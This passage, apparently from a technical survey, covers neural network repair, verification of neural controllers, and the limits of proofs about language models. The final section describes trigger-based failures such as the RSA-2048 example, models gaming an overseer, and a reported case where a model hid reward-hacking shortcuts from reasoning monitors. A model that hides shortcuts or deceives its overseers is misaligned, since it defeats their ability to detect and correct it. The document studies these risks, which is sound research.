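**Narrowing the permitted inputs** means using the network only on inputs where the proof succeeded. For network B, that leaves the inputs from −0.7 to 1, which is 85% of the range, and the network fails on every excluded input. For network A, the proofs described earlier cover the inputs from −0.4 to 0.4 and those at least 0.6 from zero, which together make up 80% of the range, but every excluded input was safe. A restriction can therefore exclude inputs that are safe but unproven, though it doesn't change the network's outputs on the remaining inputs.

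A restriction works when the operator can enforce it, for example by limiting a robot's speed. It doesn't work for an aircraft that must respond to an intruder wherever the intruder is. It also works poorly for image classifiers, because the proofs cover small neighbourhoods of particular test images and a new photograph will almost never fall inside one.

**A fallback** keeps those inputs in use but passes them to another system. At runtime, the software checks whether each input lies in a proved region, or computes a quick bound for it, and passes on any that remain undecided. The backup could be a simpler controller or a person. For ACAS Xu, it could be part of the original lookup table, which might fit in memory if it only had to cover the undecided regions.

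The backup must be trustworthy and able to act in time. Refusals must also be rare enough for the backup to handle, and CROWN's 30% refusal rate on CIFAR-10 would probably be too high. Verifiers that split the problem produce fewer refusals but can take many minutes, which is too slow for a system that must react immediately.

For some specifications, the fallback can be simple. Both small networks must output at least 0, so replacing any negative output with 0 guarantees that they meet the specification. This leaves network A's outputs unchanged and changes network B's only where they violated the specification. Lin and colleagues describe more elaborate monitors that correct a controller's unsafe actions, and point out that these always add computation at run time. A corrected output can satisfy the specification and still be a bad decision, because the correction doesn't change the computation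 that produced the original output.

### Comparing the approaches

| | Repair from counterexamples | Repair from bounds | Weights unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Locality | near the failing inputs with a patch, anywhere with retraining | anywhere, including inputs that were already correct | nowhere for a tighter proof, otherwise only on unproved inputs |
| Guarantee | needs a final verifier, which may refuse | comes with the repair if the bound reaches zero | covers the original network wherever the proof succeeds |
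| Main cost | repeated searches and proofs | bounds over many regions at every training step | longer proofs, lost inputs or a backup system |
| Advisories kept on ACAS Xu | 99.1% to 99.8% on four networks (Boetius and colleagues) | 96.1% on average over 36 networks (Lin and colleagues) | all, unless a fallback takes over |

The last step of the pessimistic argument is therefore too strong. Repair doesn't need a failing input, but without one it is hard to keep the repair targeted, because the engineer doesn't know where the network has to change, or whether it has to change at all. When an engineer has a real counterexample and needs to preserve the network's other behavior, the counterexample is normally the better starting point. Repair from bounds makes more sense when the certificate is the main goal, or when the loop keeps finding new violations.

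The strongest argument for using bounds is that every network returned as finished comes with a proof. ART stops only when its own bound proves the specification. A loop that removes every known counterexample can still end without a proof, as two of SpecRepair's 36 attempts did.

Lin and colleagues also ran a direct comparison on eight ACAS Xu networks that together cover all ten properties. They collected counterexamples with the verifier ReluVal and retrained the networks on them together with the original samples. They stopped after 20 passes through the data, when they saw no further improvement. The networks still violated their specifications in most cases, and some lost a lot of accuracy. Training on 5,000 random points from the specified regions did no better.

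That result counts against a simple version of the loop. With later tools, Boetius and colleagues repaired all 34 of their ACAS Xu networks from the first counterexamples a verifier found, and the repaired networks agreed with the originals more closely than ART's did. The comparison is indirect because Boetius and colleagues enforced only property 2, while Lin and colleagues enforced every property that applied to each network, and the two teams measured agreement on different inputs.

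*Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports figures for both approaches in one table. Its method, BIRDNN, gives each failing sample a new target based on the outputs of nearby correct samples, then retrains the network. BIRDNN reached 100% accuracy on three ACAS Xu networks in 1 to 175 seconds. The table lists ART's accuracy as 88.8% to 98.1%, in 68 to 88 seconds. But Liang and colleagues took ART's figures from another paper, and their own test measures something different, because it counts the removal of violations as well as agreement on correct samples. BIRDNN also provides only a statistical guarantee, whereas ART provides a proof.

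None of these comparisons tests a bound-based method against a current counterexample-guided loop on the same networks and specifications, with the same final verifier. So we can't say how much of the difference in side effects comes from having a counterexample and how much comes from the retraining.

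## Neural controllers: when the fault may lie in the safety certificate

The repairs described so far apply to networks whose outputs can be judged one input at a time. A network that steers a car or a spacecraft is harder to judge, because each output changes the next input, and an action that looks harmless now can cause a crash fifty steps later. A safety proof therefore has to cover whole trajectories, which requires a model of how the physical system moves and often a second learned function, the safety certificate. When the proof fails, the fault may lie in the network, the model or the certificate.

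A toy example shows the difficulty. Let x be a car's position across its lane, with the middle at 0 and the edges at −1 and 1. At each step, the controller network outputs a correction u = −1.5x, so the next position is x + u = −x/2. The car crosses to the other side of the lane but halves its distance from the middle, so the controller keeps it safely in the lane from every starting point there.

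### Enclosing every future state

**Reachability analysis** computes, step by step, a set that contains every state the system could reach from the given starting states. If this set never includes an unsafe state, the controller is safe for the period covered. But each step starts from the previous set, including any states in it that the real system can't reach, so the overestimate can grow.

If the car starts between −0.5 and 0.5, the correction is between −0.75 and 0.75. An interval method that adds the two ranges, ignoring that u depends on x, puts the next position between −1.25 and 1.25, which already extends outside the lane. After three steps the computed range is about ±7.8, while the real car is within 0.0625 of the middle.

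This failed proof is harder to follow up than one from CROWN, because CROWN gives a worst input that an engineer can run through the network. The enclosure at step 40 may contain unsafe states that no trajectory reaches, and it doesn't show which starting state to try.

### The 2026 competition on neural control systems

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, tested four tools on 12 benchmarks, including cruise control, aircraft collision avoidance, a quadrotor and spacecraft docking. The controllers are small, with at most about a thousand units each. At least one tool proved the specification in 14 of the benchmarks' 23 cases, tools refuted it in seven, and two remain open.

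| Tool | Cases reported | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CORA | 23 | 13 | 7 | 3 |
| CROWN-Reach | 22 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 17 | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The table counts a proof only if it covers all the starting states. It omits the fourth tool, immrax, which reported on six cases and assumed a different model of the controller.

The refutations are more reliable than an ordinary simulation. CORA, for example, simulates random runs. If one violates the specification, CORA encloses that single run with reachability analysis to rule out numerical error.

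Some proofs clearly failed because of the verification tool. JuliaReach could prove that the quadrotor reaches its target height and stays there only for a range of starting states a hundred times narrower in each direction than the full range. CORA proved it for the full range in 33 seconds, and CROWN-Reach did so in 58 minutes after splitting the range into 1,024 pieces.

The docking case is still unresolved. The spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that falls as it approaches its target. CORA's simulations looked stable, but its enclosure grew out of control. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear speed limit, but the starting states probably matter too. In the worst of them, the spacecraft moves at 0.396 metres per second when the limit is 0.403, so an enclosure that overestimates the speed by even 2% crosses the limit. JuliaReach succeeded with the range of starting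 velocities halved.

The other open case is a cart that must balance a pole and bring it almost completely to rest. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so the enclosure can grow over 500 steps. CORA proved a version with the starting ranges cut to 40% of their width.

Training also affects how hard a controller is to verify. In a navigation benchmark, CORA verified that two robot controllers were safe. It took 412 seconds for the one trained in the standard way and 2.3 seconds for the one trained on whole sets of states.

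### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

Another kind of proof avoids following the system through time. It uses a function of the state whose conditions involve only one step. Write f(x) for the state that follows x under the controller. A **barrier function** B must satisfy three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x
- if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(f(x)) ≤ 0

The function defines a boundary. The system starts on one side, the unsafe states are on the other, and no step crosses the boundary, so the system stays safe forever. In continuous time, a common version of the third condition is dB/dt ≤ −αB for some positive α, which stops B from rising through zero.

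A **Lyapunov function** V proves that the system settles at a target state, here 0:

- V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x
- V(f(x)) < V(x) for every x other than 0

It resembles the energy of a ball rolling in a bowl, which friction reduces until the ball rests at the bottom. For the car, V(x) = x² works because each step divides V by four.

Such functions are hard to find by hand for complicated systems, so researchers train neural networks to represent them. Control engineers call the trained function a safety certificate, but "certificate function" is less confusing because the function proves nothing until a verifier has checked its conditions.

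Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, train a close relative of the barrier function. Let h(x) ≤ 0 mean that state x is safe. Their ideal function V(x) is the largest value that h takes anywhere on the trajectory from x. A trained network only approximates it, so they verify two conditions:

- if V(x) ≤ 0, then h(x) ≤ 0
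- if V(x) ≤ 0, then V(f(x)) ≤ 0

If both hold, the controller keeps the system safe when it starts in any state where V is zero or less, so an engineer can use that region as the set of permitted starting states. Yang and colleagues replace any nonlinear physics with a trained ReLU network. The controller, the physics model and V then form one network that an ordinary verifier can check.

### A safe controller with a bad certificate function

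For the car, h(x) = |x| − 1. Suppose training produces V(x) = |x − 0.4| − 0.6, which is zero or less between −0.2 and 1. All those positions are in the lane, so the first condition holds. The second condition fails because the car moves from x = 0.8, where V is −0.2, to x = −0.4, where V is 0.2.

This counterexample is genuine, because the combined network breaks its specification at x = 0.8. But the controller is fine, since at −0.4 the car is still in its lane and it keeps getting closer to the middle. The function V(x) = |x| − 1 satisfies both conditions for the same controller, so an engineer who retrained the controller would be repairing the wrong network.

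A failed proof has four suspects: the controller, the certificate function, the model of the system and the verifier. If the verifier returns a state x, three checks help to tell them apart:

1. **Recompute V(x), h(x) and V(f(x)).** If the conditions hold at x, the verifier's answer was wrong or relied on a tolerance.
2. **Compare f(x) with what the real system does from x,** or with a more detailed simulator. If the condition fails only under the model's prediction, the model is at fault.
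3. **Follow the trajectory from x.** If it reaches an unsafe state, the controller doesn't keep the system safe from x. If it stays safe, suspect the certificate function.

The third check is conclusive only when the trajectory becomes unsafe. A safe run could still fail later, so showing that the controller is safe requires a proof, such as a better certificate function. An unsafe run doesn't always mean the controller needs replacing. If x is a fast car one metre from a wall, no controller can prevent the crash, and the right repair is to remove x from the permitted starting states.

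Yang and colleagues found such a fault in a function that other researchers had used, without verifying it, as a safety filter for a real robot dog. The robot started from a state where the function was negative and later violated its safety constraint. Their verified function excludes that state, and the robot's controller is unchanged.

The ARCH results include two clear examples in which the model decides the verdict. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that a controller brings a pendulum into a safe range of angles within half a second and keeps it there for the next half-second. They assumed that the controller updates its output every 0.05 seconds, as the benchmark specifies. immrax assumes continuous updates, and under that assumption a simulated run misses the deadline. (On another case, attitude control, the competition's results table lists a refutation by immrax, but the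 accompanying text describes a proof.)

In the second example, an aircraft starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second, and the pilot can choose from several accelerations after each advisory. Using the same networks in both cases, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the aircraft avoids a near collision if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, and refuted this if the pilot always picks the worst one.

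When the verifier returns only "unknown", there is no x to check, and all four suspects remain.

### Training the function on its counterexamples

Yang and colleagues keep the controller fixed and repair the certificate function in a loop between a learner and a verifier:

1. Train V on random states to approximate the ideal function.
2. Search for counterexamples with a gradient attack, a thousand at a time, and retrain V on them. If V(x) ≤ 0 at an unsafe state, training raises V(x). If the system leaves the region in one step, training lowers V(f(x)) relative to V(x).
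3. When the attack stops finding counterexamples, run a mixed-integer solver over the whole state space. If it proves both conditions, stop. Otherwise, add its counterexample and go back to step 2.

The loop can satisfy both conditions trivially by making V positive everywhere, but then the region is empty and the proof is useless. In some experiments, the region shrank until it disappeared. Yang and colleagues counter this by looking for safe states just outside the region from which the system enters it in one step, and training V so that the region includes them.

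The loop produced verified functions for all nine control tasks, though it is not guaranteed to succeed on a new one. The verified regions covered between 40% and 96% of the states from which the controller stayed safe in a 100-step simulation. The lowest share was for a robot arm, where the solver had to run 15 times. The verified region there left out 60% of the states that were safe in simulation, but this is a limitation of the function and gives no reason to change the controller.

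In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) replace the gradient attack with a search for whole regions of counterexamples. They train decision trees to separate violating states from the rest, then sample new counterexamples from the regions the trees mark out. On the robot arm, this raised average coverage from 49% to 70% and cut total time from about 2.2 hours to 29 minutes. On the cart and pole, coverage barely changed, from 46% to 45%, probably because box-shaped regions fit that task's curved boundaries badly.

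When the verifier is inconclusive, their loop continues training. An inconclusive result gives the loop no counterexample to add, so it contributes nothing to the repair. If the loop runs out of iterations, it returns a function without a proof.

Clement and colleagues used one verified function, V, to supervise a model race car. At each step, the system predicts where the main controller's action would lead, and a backup controller takes over if V is positive there. In five simulated runs with obstacles, the main controller alone crashed every time, the backup alone crashed four times, and the supervised system never crashed.

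The backup controller crashed in the simulator even though it is the controller the proof covers. The crashes don't contradict the proof, which assumes an exact model and a corridor of constant width, because the simulator added obstacles, disturbances and a 0.11-second steering delay. The supervised system didn't crash, but it could also brake, so its record is only partial evidence for the certificate function.

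### When the solver answers up to a tolerance

Models of physical systems often contain sines and exponentials, which a mixed-integer solver can't handle exactly. dReal, a solver built for such formulas, allows a small tolerance δ that the user chooses. When it searches for a state that violates a condition, it returns either "unsat", which proves that no such state exists, or "δ-sat", which means that some state counts as a violation once every inequality is loosened by δ. That state may not be a real violation.

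Suppose the car's certificate function is V(x) = |x − 0.2| − 0.6. Its region runs from −0.4 to 0.8, and the next position always lies between −0.4 and 0.2, so both conditions hold. But from x = 0.8 the car lands on the region's edge, where V is 0. A violation requires V(f(x)) > 0, but with a tolerance of 0.001 dReal accepts V(f(x)) > −0.001, so it may return x = 0.8 even though the controller and the function are both correct.

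A smaller tolerance doesn't help here, because the function has no slack. With V(x) = |x| − 1 instead, the next value is never above −0.5, and dReal would return "unsat". Since x = 0.8 is not a violation, retraining the controller on it would make no sense, but retraining the function on it is reasonable because that pushes the function towards the slack that the solver needs.

Lyapunov functions always have this problem near the target. With V(x) = x², each step lowers V by 0.75x², which is less than 0.001 when the car is within about 0.036 of the middle. The usual remedy is to exclude a small neighbourhood of the target from the query, but then the proof doesn't cover behaviour inside it.

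Yang and colleagues' mixed-integer solver has a milder version of the same weakness. It can't express a strict inequality, so it searches for V(f(x)) ≥ 0 instead of V(f(x)) > 0, and it accepts small numerical errors. A state it returns can therefore be a tie, where V(f(x)) = 0. Yang and colleagues expect ties to be rare, because ties occur only on the edge of the region, and a little more training usually removes them.

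### The cersyve benchmark

Yang and colleagues turned their nine tasks into a benchmark, cersyve, which supplies each certificate function as it was before and after the counterexample training. The simplest task is to bring a moving object to rest without crossing a boundary. Before fine-tuning, the function's region, the set of states it certifies as safe, was larger than the set from which the controller is really safe, and the system left the region in one step from many states near its edge. Fine-tuning changed only this region. After 28.5 seconds, the region had shrunk to 94% of the safe states, and the solver verified it in half a second.

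The 2025 verification competition used 12 cersyve problems. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN proved six and found counterexamples for the other six. You would expect an even split if the functions fail before fine-tuning and pass after it, but the published results don't separate the two versions.

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Undecided or wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 6 | 6 | 0 |
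| NeuralSAT | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| PyRAT | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| NNV | 0 | 3 | 9 |

CORA also reported six proofs, along with five counterexamples and one wrong answer. The invalid certificate functions were easy to detect, since even SobolBox found all six violations. Proving the six valid functions was harder, and PyRAT reached no verdict on four of them. The lack of a verdict would not have given an engineer a reason to change either the function or the controller.

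The same competition included 80 problems about a Lyapunov function for a simulated quadrotor. α,β-CROWN, the only tool with results, proved 68 and refuted 12. In these problems, a trained network also simulates the quadrotor's physics, so someone would have to run all three checks on the 12 counterexamples before blaming the controller.

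## Language models and the alignment of more capable systems

A large language model is also a function from numbers to numbers, so a verifier could in principle bound its outputs. But language models are far larger than the networks verifiers can handle, and most of what developers want from them has no formal specification.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

The 2026 competition tests robustness on two vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models. Each has roughly 70,000 parameters, about a millionth as many as a language model with 70 billion. Ladner and colleagues report that the designers kept these networks shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. The sentence classifiers in safeNLP are smaller, with about 4,000 parameters, and proofs about them don't cover the language model that prepares their input.

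The number of parameters is only one obstacle. The competition also includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of the problems for that classifier let only a single pixel change.

Memory is a more immediate limit, because CROWN normally has to fit the network's weights and its own coefficients onto one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, address this with two techniques from the training of large models. The first splits each layer's calculation between two processors. On a network with a single hidden layer and about a billion weights, it cut peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. On deeper networks it had to use plain intervals for some inner layers, and on a six-layer network the bounds changed by almost 800. The second technique stores the weights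 in pieces and reassembles each layer only when CROWN needs it. It cut peak memory by 34% to 39% without changing the bounds. More hardware can solve part of the memory problem, but it doesn't stop bounds from getting looser with depth.

### Specifications for text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier that can only run the model would have to try every prompt in the worst case. A proof needs a set of prompts with some structure that the verifier can use.

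Agarwal and colleagues suggest translating the model into a weighted automaton, a machine with finitely many states that assigns a number to each string of tokens. Computer scientists already know how to check many properties of such machines. But the translation covers only one-layer transformers, and it starts from a table with a row for every string up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a maximum length of only two, the table would have 2.5 billion rows.

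Specifying the output is even harder. Nobody knows how to write "never help someone plan a violent crime" as an inequality between output numbers, so developers usually have a person or another model judge each response.

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) assume a judge that identifies harmful responses and ask how likely a model is to produce one to a fixed prompt. Random sampling is weak evidence when harmful responses are rare, because a run of harmless responses gives only an upper limit on the probability of a harmful one.

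Nazeri and colleagues' method searches for harmful responses and adds up their probabilities. A language model picks one token at a time at random, so the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the search finds two harmful responses with probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.00003, the chance of harm is at least 0.00013. This holds however the responses were found, so the search can steer the model towards harmful responses by changing its internal values. This falsifier supplies harmful examples for retraining, but finding none would not show that the model is safe.

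### What tests leave open

Without a formal specification, developers rely mostly on tests. When a language model fails a test, the developer gets a transcript of what the model was asked and what it did. The problem described in the pessimistic argument, a missing failing input, therefore rarely arises for language models. Developers have difficulty instead when the tests find no failures.

In 2019, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher then working at OpenAI, calculated how much reassurance clean tests provide. Suppose a model has the same unknown chance of failing on every use, and every value of that chance is equally likely beforehand. After n tests without a failure, the probability of at least one failure in the next m uses is

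m / (m + n + 1).

After a million tests without a failure, the probability of a failure in the next thousand uses is about 0.1%. Over the next million uses, which a popular model reaches very quickly, the probability is about one half. This calculation doesn't apply if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

### Verification as a more permissive attack

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, considered this problem in 2018. He worried mainly about malign failures, in which a system competently pursues a goal that nobody intended. He put ordinary mistakes aside because he thought ruling them all out was neither necessary nor possible.

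One approach Christiano discussed is adversarial training, in which an adversary searches for inputs that cause a catastrophe and the developer trains the model on those it finds. The adversary will probably miss some. Christiano imagined that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, so finding the 40th would take about 35,000 years. The model might still encounter that failure sooner in deployment, because the world is so much more complex than any training procedure.

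Verification addresses the same problem by trying to prove that no attack works. The most direct proof would list every input with an acceptable output for each, but that list would be impossibly long. Christiano proposed giving the adversary extra powers, so that it can use attacks that no real input could carry out. If the adversary still can't make the model fail, no real input can either. Carefully chosen powers make the adversary's search easier and the proof shorter.

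For example, an ordinary adversary attacking the safe network A can choose only x, but the triangle relaxation also lets it choose each uncertain unit's output from anywhere in the triangle. The spurious counterexample at x = 0 is therefore a pseudo-attack produced by the failed proof.

Christiano thought complexity might be manageable if developers trained models to be easy to verify. He saw the lack of a specification as more likely to be a fatal problem. He suggested using a slow but trusted model of a human overseer as the specification, or extending a program that recognises catastrophes to also cover pseudo-attacks. He considered none of his suggestions satisfactory alone. A critic objected that most verification methods evaluate the specification very often, which takes a lot of resources when the specification is an overseer. Christiano replied that the overhead might be small if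 the required property were easy to satisfy and the model's main task were hard.

### Relaxed adversarial training

Some failures are easy to describe but impossible to trigger in a test. Christiano's example is a model that behaves well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. A tester can't produce that input, but it might appear after the model is deployed.

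**Relaxed adversarial training** lets the adversary describe a kind of input instead of producing one. Christiano called such a description a pseudo-input. In Hubinger's version, training works as follows:

1. The adversary examines the model and proposes a description, such as "the text contains the factors of RSA-2048".
2. An overseer estimates how likely such inputs are in real use, and how likely the model is to behave unacceptably on them.
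3. Training penalises the model by the product of the two probabilities.

If one input in 1,000 fits the description and the overseer expects unacceptable behaviour on half of those, the penalty is 0.0005. If the penalty ignored how likely an input is to fit the description, the adversary could always win with a description like "an input that would make the model want to kill everyone". Christiano's version had to forbid such descriptions, while Hubinger's gives them little weight if the overseer thinks such inputs are unlikely.

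The overseer has to predict behaviour on inputs it can't run, so it must understand the model's internal workings. Hubinger proposed using an enhanced version of the model as both adversary and overseer, and concluded that the approach depends on progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks.

Another objection is that training against the overseer's judgement could teach the model to satisfy the overseer without becoming safe, which would make its bad behaviour harder to detect. Hubinger accepted that this was one of the main concerns. He hoped to have the overseer check for a simpler property that rules out deception, so that the check would only have to work on a model that was not yet deceptive. This is plausible, but it depends on finding such a property and enforcing it early enough.

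Like repair from bounds, relaxed adversarial training can correct a fault that doesn't exist, because the overseer may be wrong about the model, just as a relaxation can be wrong about network A. Unlike a proved bound, an overseer's estimate of zero doesn't certify anything.

### Limits on certifying alignment

Ayushi Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, argues that no procedure for certifying alignment can have all of these properties:

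- **soundness**, meaning that it never certifies a misaligned system
- **generality**, meaning that it certifies every aligned system and that its certificates cover every possible input
- **tractability**, meaning that it finishes in time polynomial in the size of the system

Agarwal supports this with separate arguments from complexity, internal structure and finite evidence, and they are not equally convincing.

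A sound and general procedure has to decide every case correctly, which is NP-complete even for simple specifications of ReLU networks, as described earlier. The procedure therefore can't be tractable unless P = NP. For transformers with unlimited precision or unlimited room to write out their reasoning, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. Deployed models have limits on both, so undecidability doesn't strictly apply to them.

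Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their weights, changes a network's internals but none of its outputs. Agarwal assumes that two networks with identical outputs can still differ in alignment. If they do, a sound procedure will be wrong about one of them, because it must give both the same verdict. But two networks that agree on every input will also agree in every new situation. Most of the evidence offered for this assumption concerns systems that behave alike in training but differently afterwards, which is a much weaker kind of agreement. The assumption also contradicts the complexity argument, which requires alignment to depend only on what the network computes.

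A fast procedure can test only finitely many inputs, and two systems can agree on all of them but differ on others. This objection applies to testing but not to methods that analyze the weights, such as interval propagation.

The conclusion still holds despite these problems, because the complexity argument is enough by itself, assuming P ≠ NP. The same argument shows that any verifier that is sound and always fast must always refuse to certify some safe networks.

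Giving up one of the properties makes the other two achievable. Without a time limit, a complete verifier can decide any specification it can express for a ReLU network. A developer who gives up generality can get fast, sound proofs, but only for a limited set of inputs or for some of the safe systems. Giving up soundness leaves statistical tests, which can put an upper bound on how often a model fails on inputs like those tested. Agarwal recommends combining these approaches. All of them need a precise specification to check, and alignment has no agreed mathematical definition.

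### Failing examples that didn't lead to a repair

Training a model on many counterexamples may not fix it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested this in 2022 on a deliberately simple task. A language model continued short stories, and a classifier with about 300 million parameters had to reject any continuation in which somebody got hurt. The researchers paid people to write examples that fooled the classifier, gave them software to help, and trained the classifier on several thousand of these examples.

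| | Before adversarial training | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Injuries missed on ordinary stories | 0.003% | 0.002% |
| Time for a person with the software to find a failure | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The change on ordinary stories was well within the margin of error. The time needed for an attack doubled to about half an hour, which is still very little for a determined attacker. Later classifiers resisted most of the examples written against earlier ones, so the training fixed much of what the attackers had found, but people could still find new examples. Redwood later said that its first account had been too positive for such weak results.

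The study is old, and its researchers expected larger models to learn more from each example. It still shows the same problem as the repair loop that kept receiving weak counterexamples, where each correction fixed a violation but left another close by.

A repair can also remove the evidence of a fault and leave the fault in place. Google described such a case in October 2026 in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During one training run, the company had accidentally exposed a model's written reasoning to a penalty for taking shortcuts. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

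The model could avoid the penalty either by not taking a shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it, so anyone who judged the repair by reading the model's reasoning would have overestimated its success. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Critics saw the same danger in relaxed adversarial training, where the check used to find bad behaviour becomes part of the training.

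### Proofs that also explain

An engineer learns very little about how a network works from most of the proofs described so far. A solver can prove network A safe by checking every on/off case, but someone who notices that two of its units cancel the x term can prove it in one line and also knows why the network is safe.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained small transformers to output the largest number in a short list, then proved lower bounds on their accuracy. The simplest proof runs the model on every possible list, which takes about 16.8 million runs for lists of four numbers with 64 possible values each. A shorter proof has to use some understanding of how the model works, for example that it attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output.

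"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" compared 102 ways of proving a lower bound on a model's accuracy, using 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and more accurate understanding gave tighter bounds for proofs of the same kind. A proof is therefore a useful test of an explanation, since a mistaken account of the model should lead to a weak bound or a long proof.

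Building a proof on an explanation of the model could also make a failed proof more informative. The engineer can look for the part of the explanation that lost the most precision and study the corresponding part of the model. This doesn't supply a failing input, but it might show whether the model is doing something unexpected or the explanation is incomplete.

The main difficulty, which bound propagation shares, is that real models contain many small irregularities that no explanation accounts for, and a proof has to allow for the worst case of each. Gross and colleagues found that the resulting errors compound as the proof combines different parts of the model. If this happens even in a transformer that finds the largest of a few numbers, useful guarantees about a large language model will need either much more complete explanations or a weaker standard than proof.
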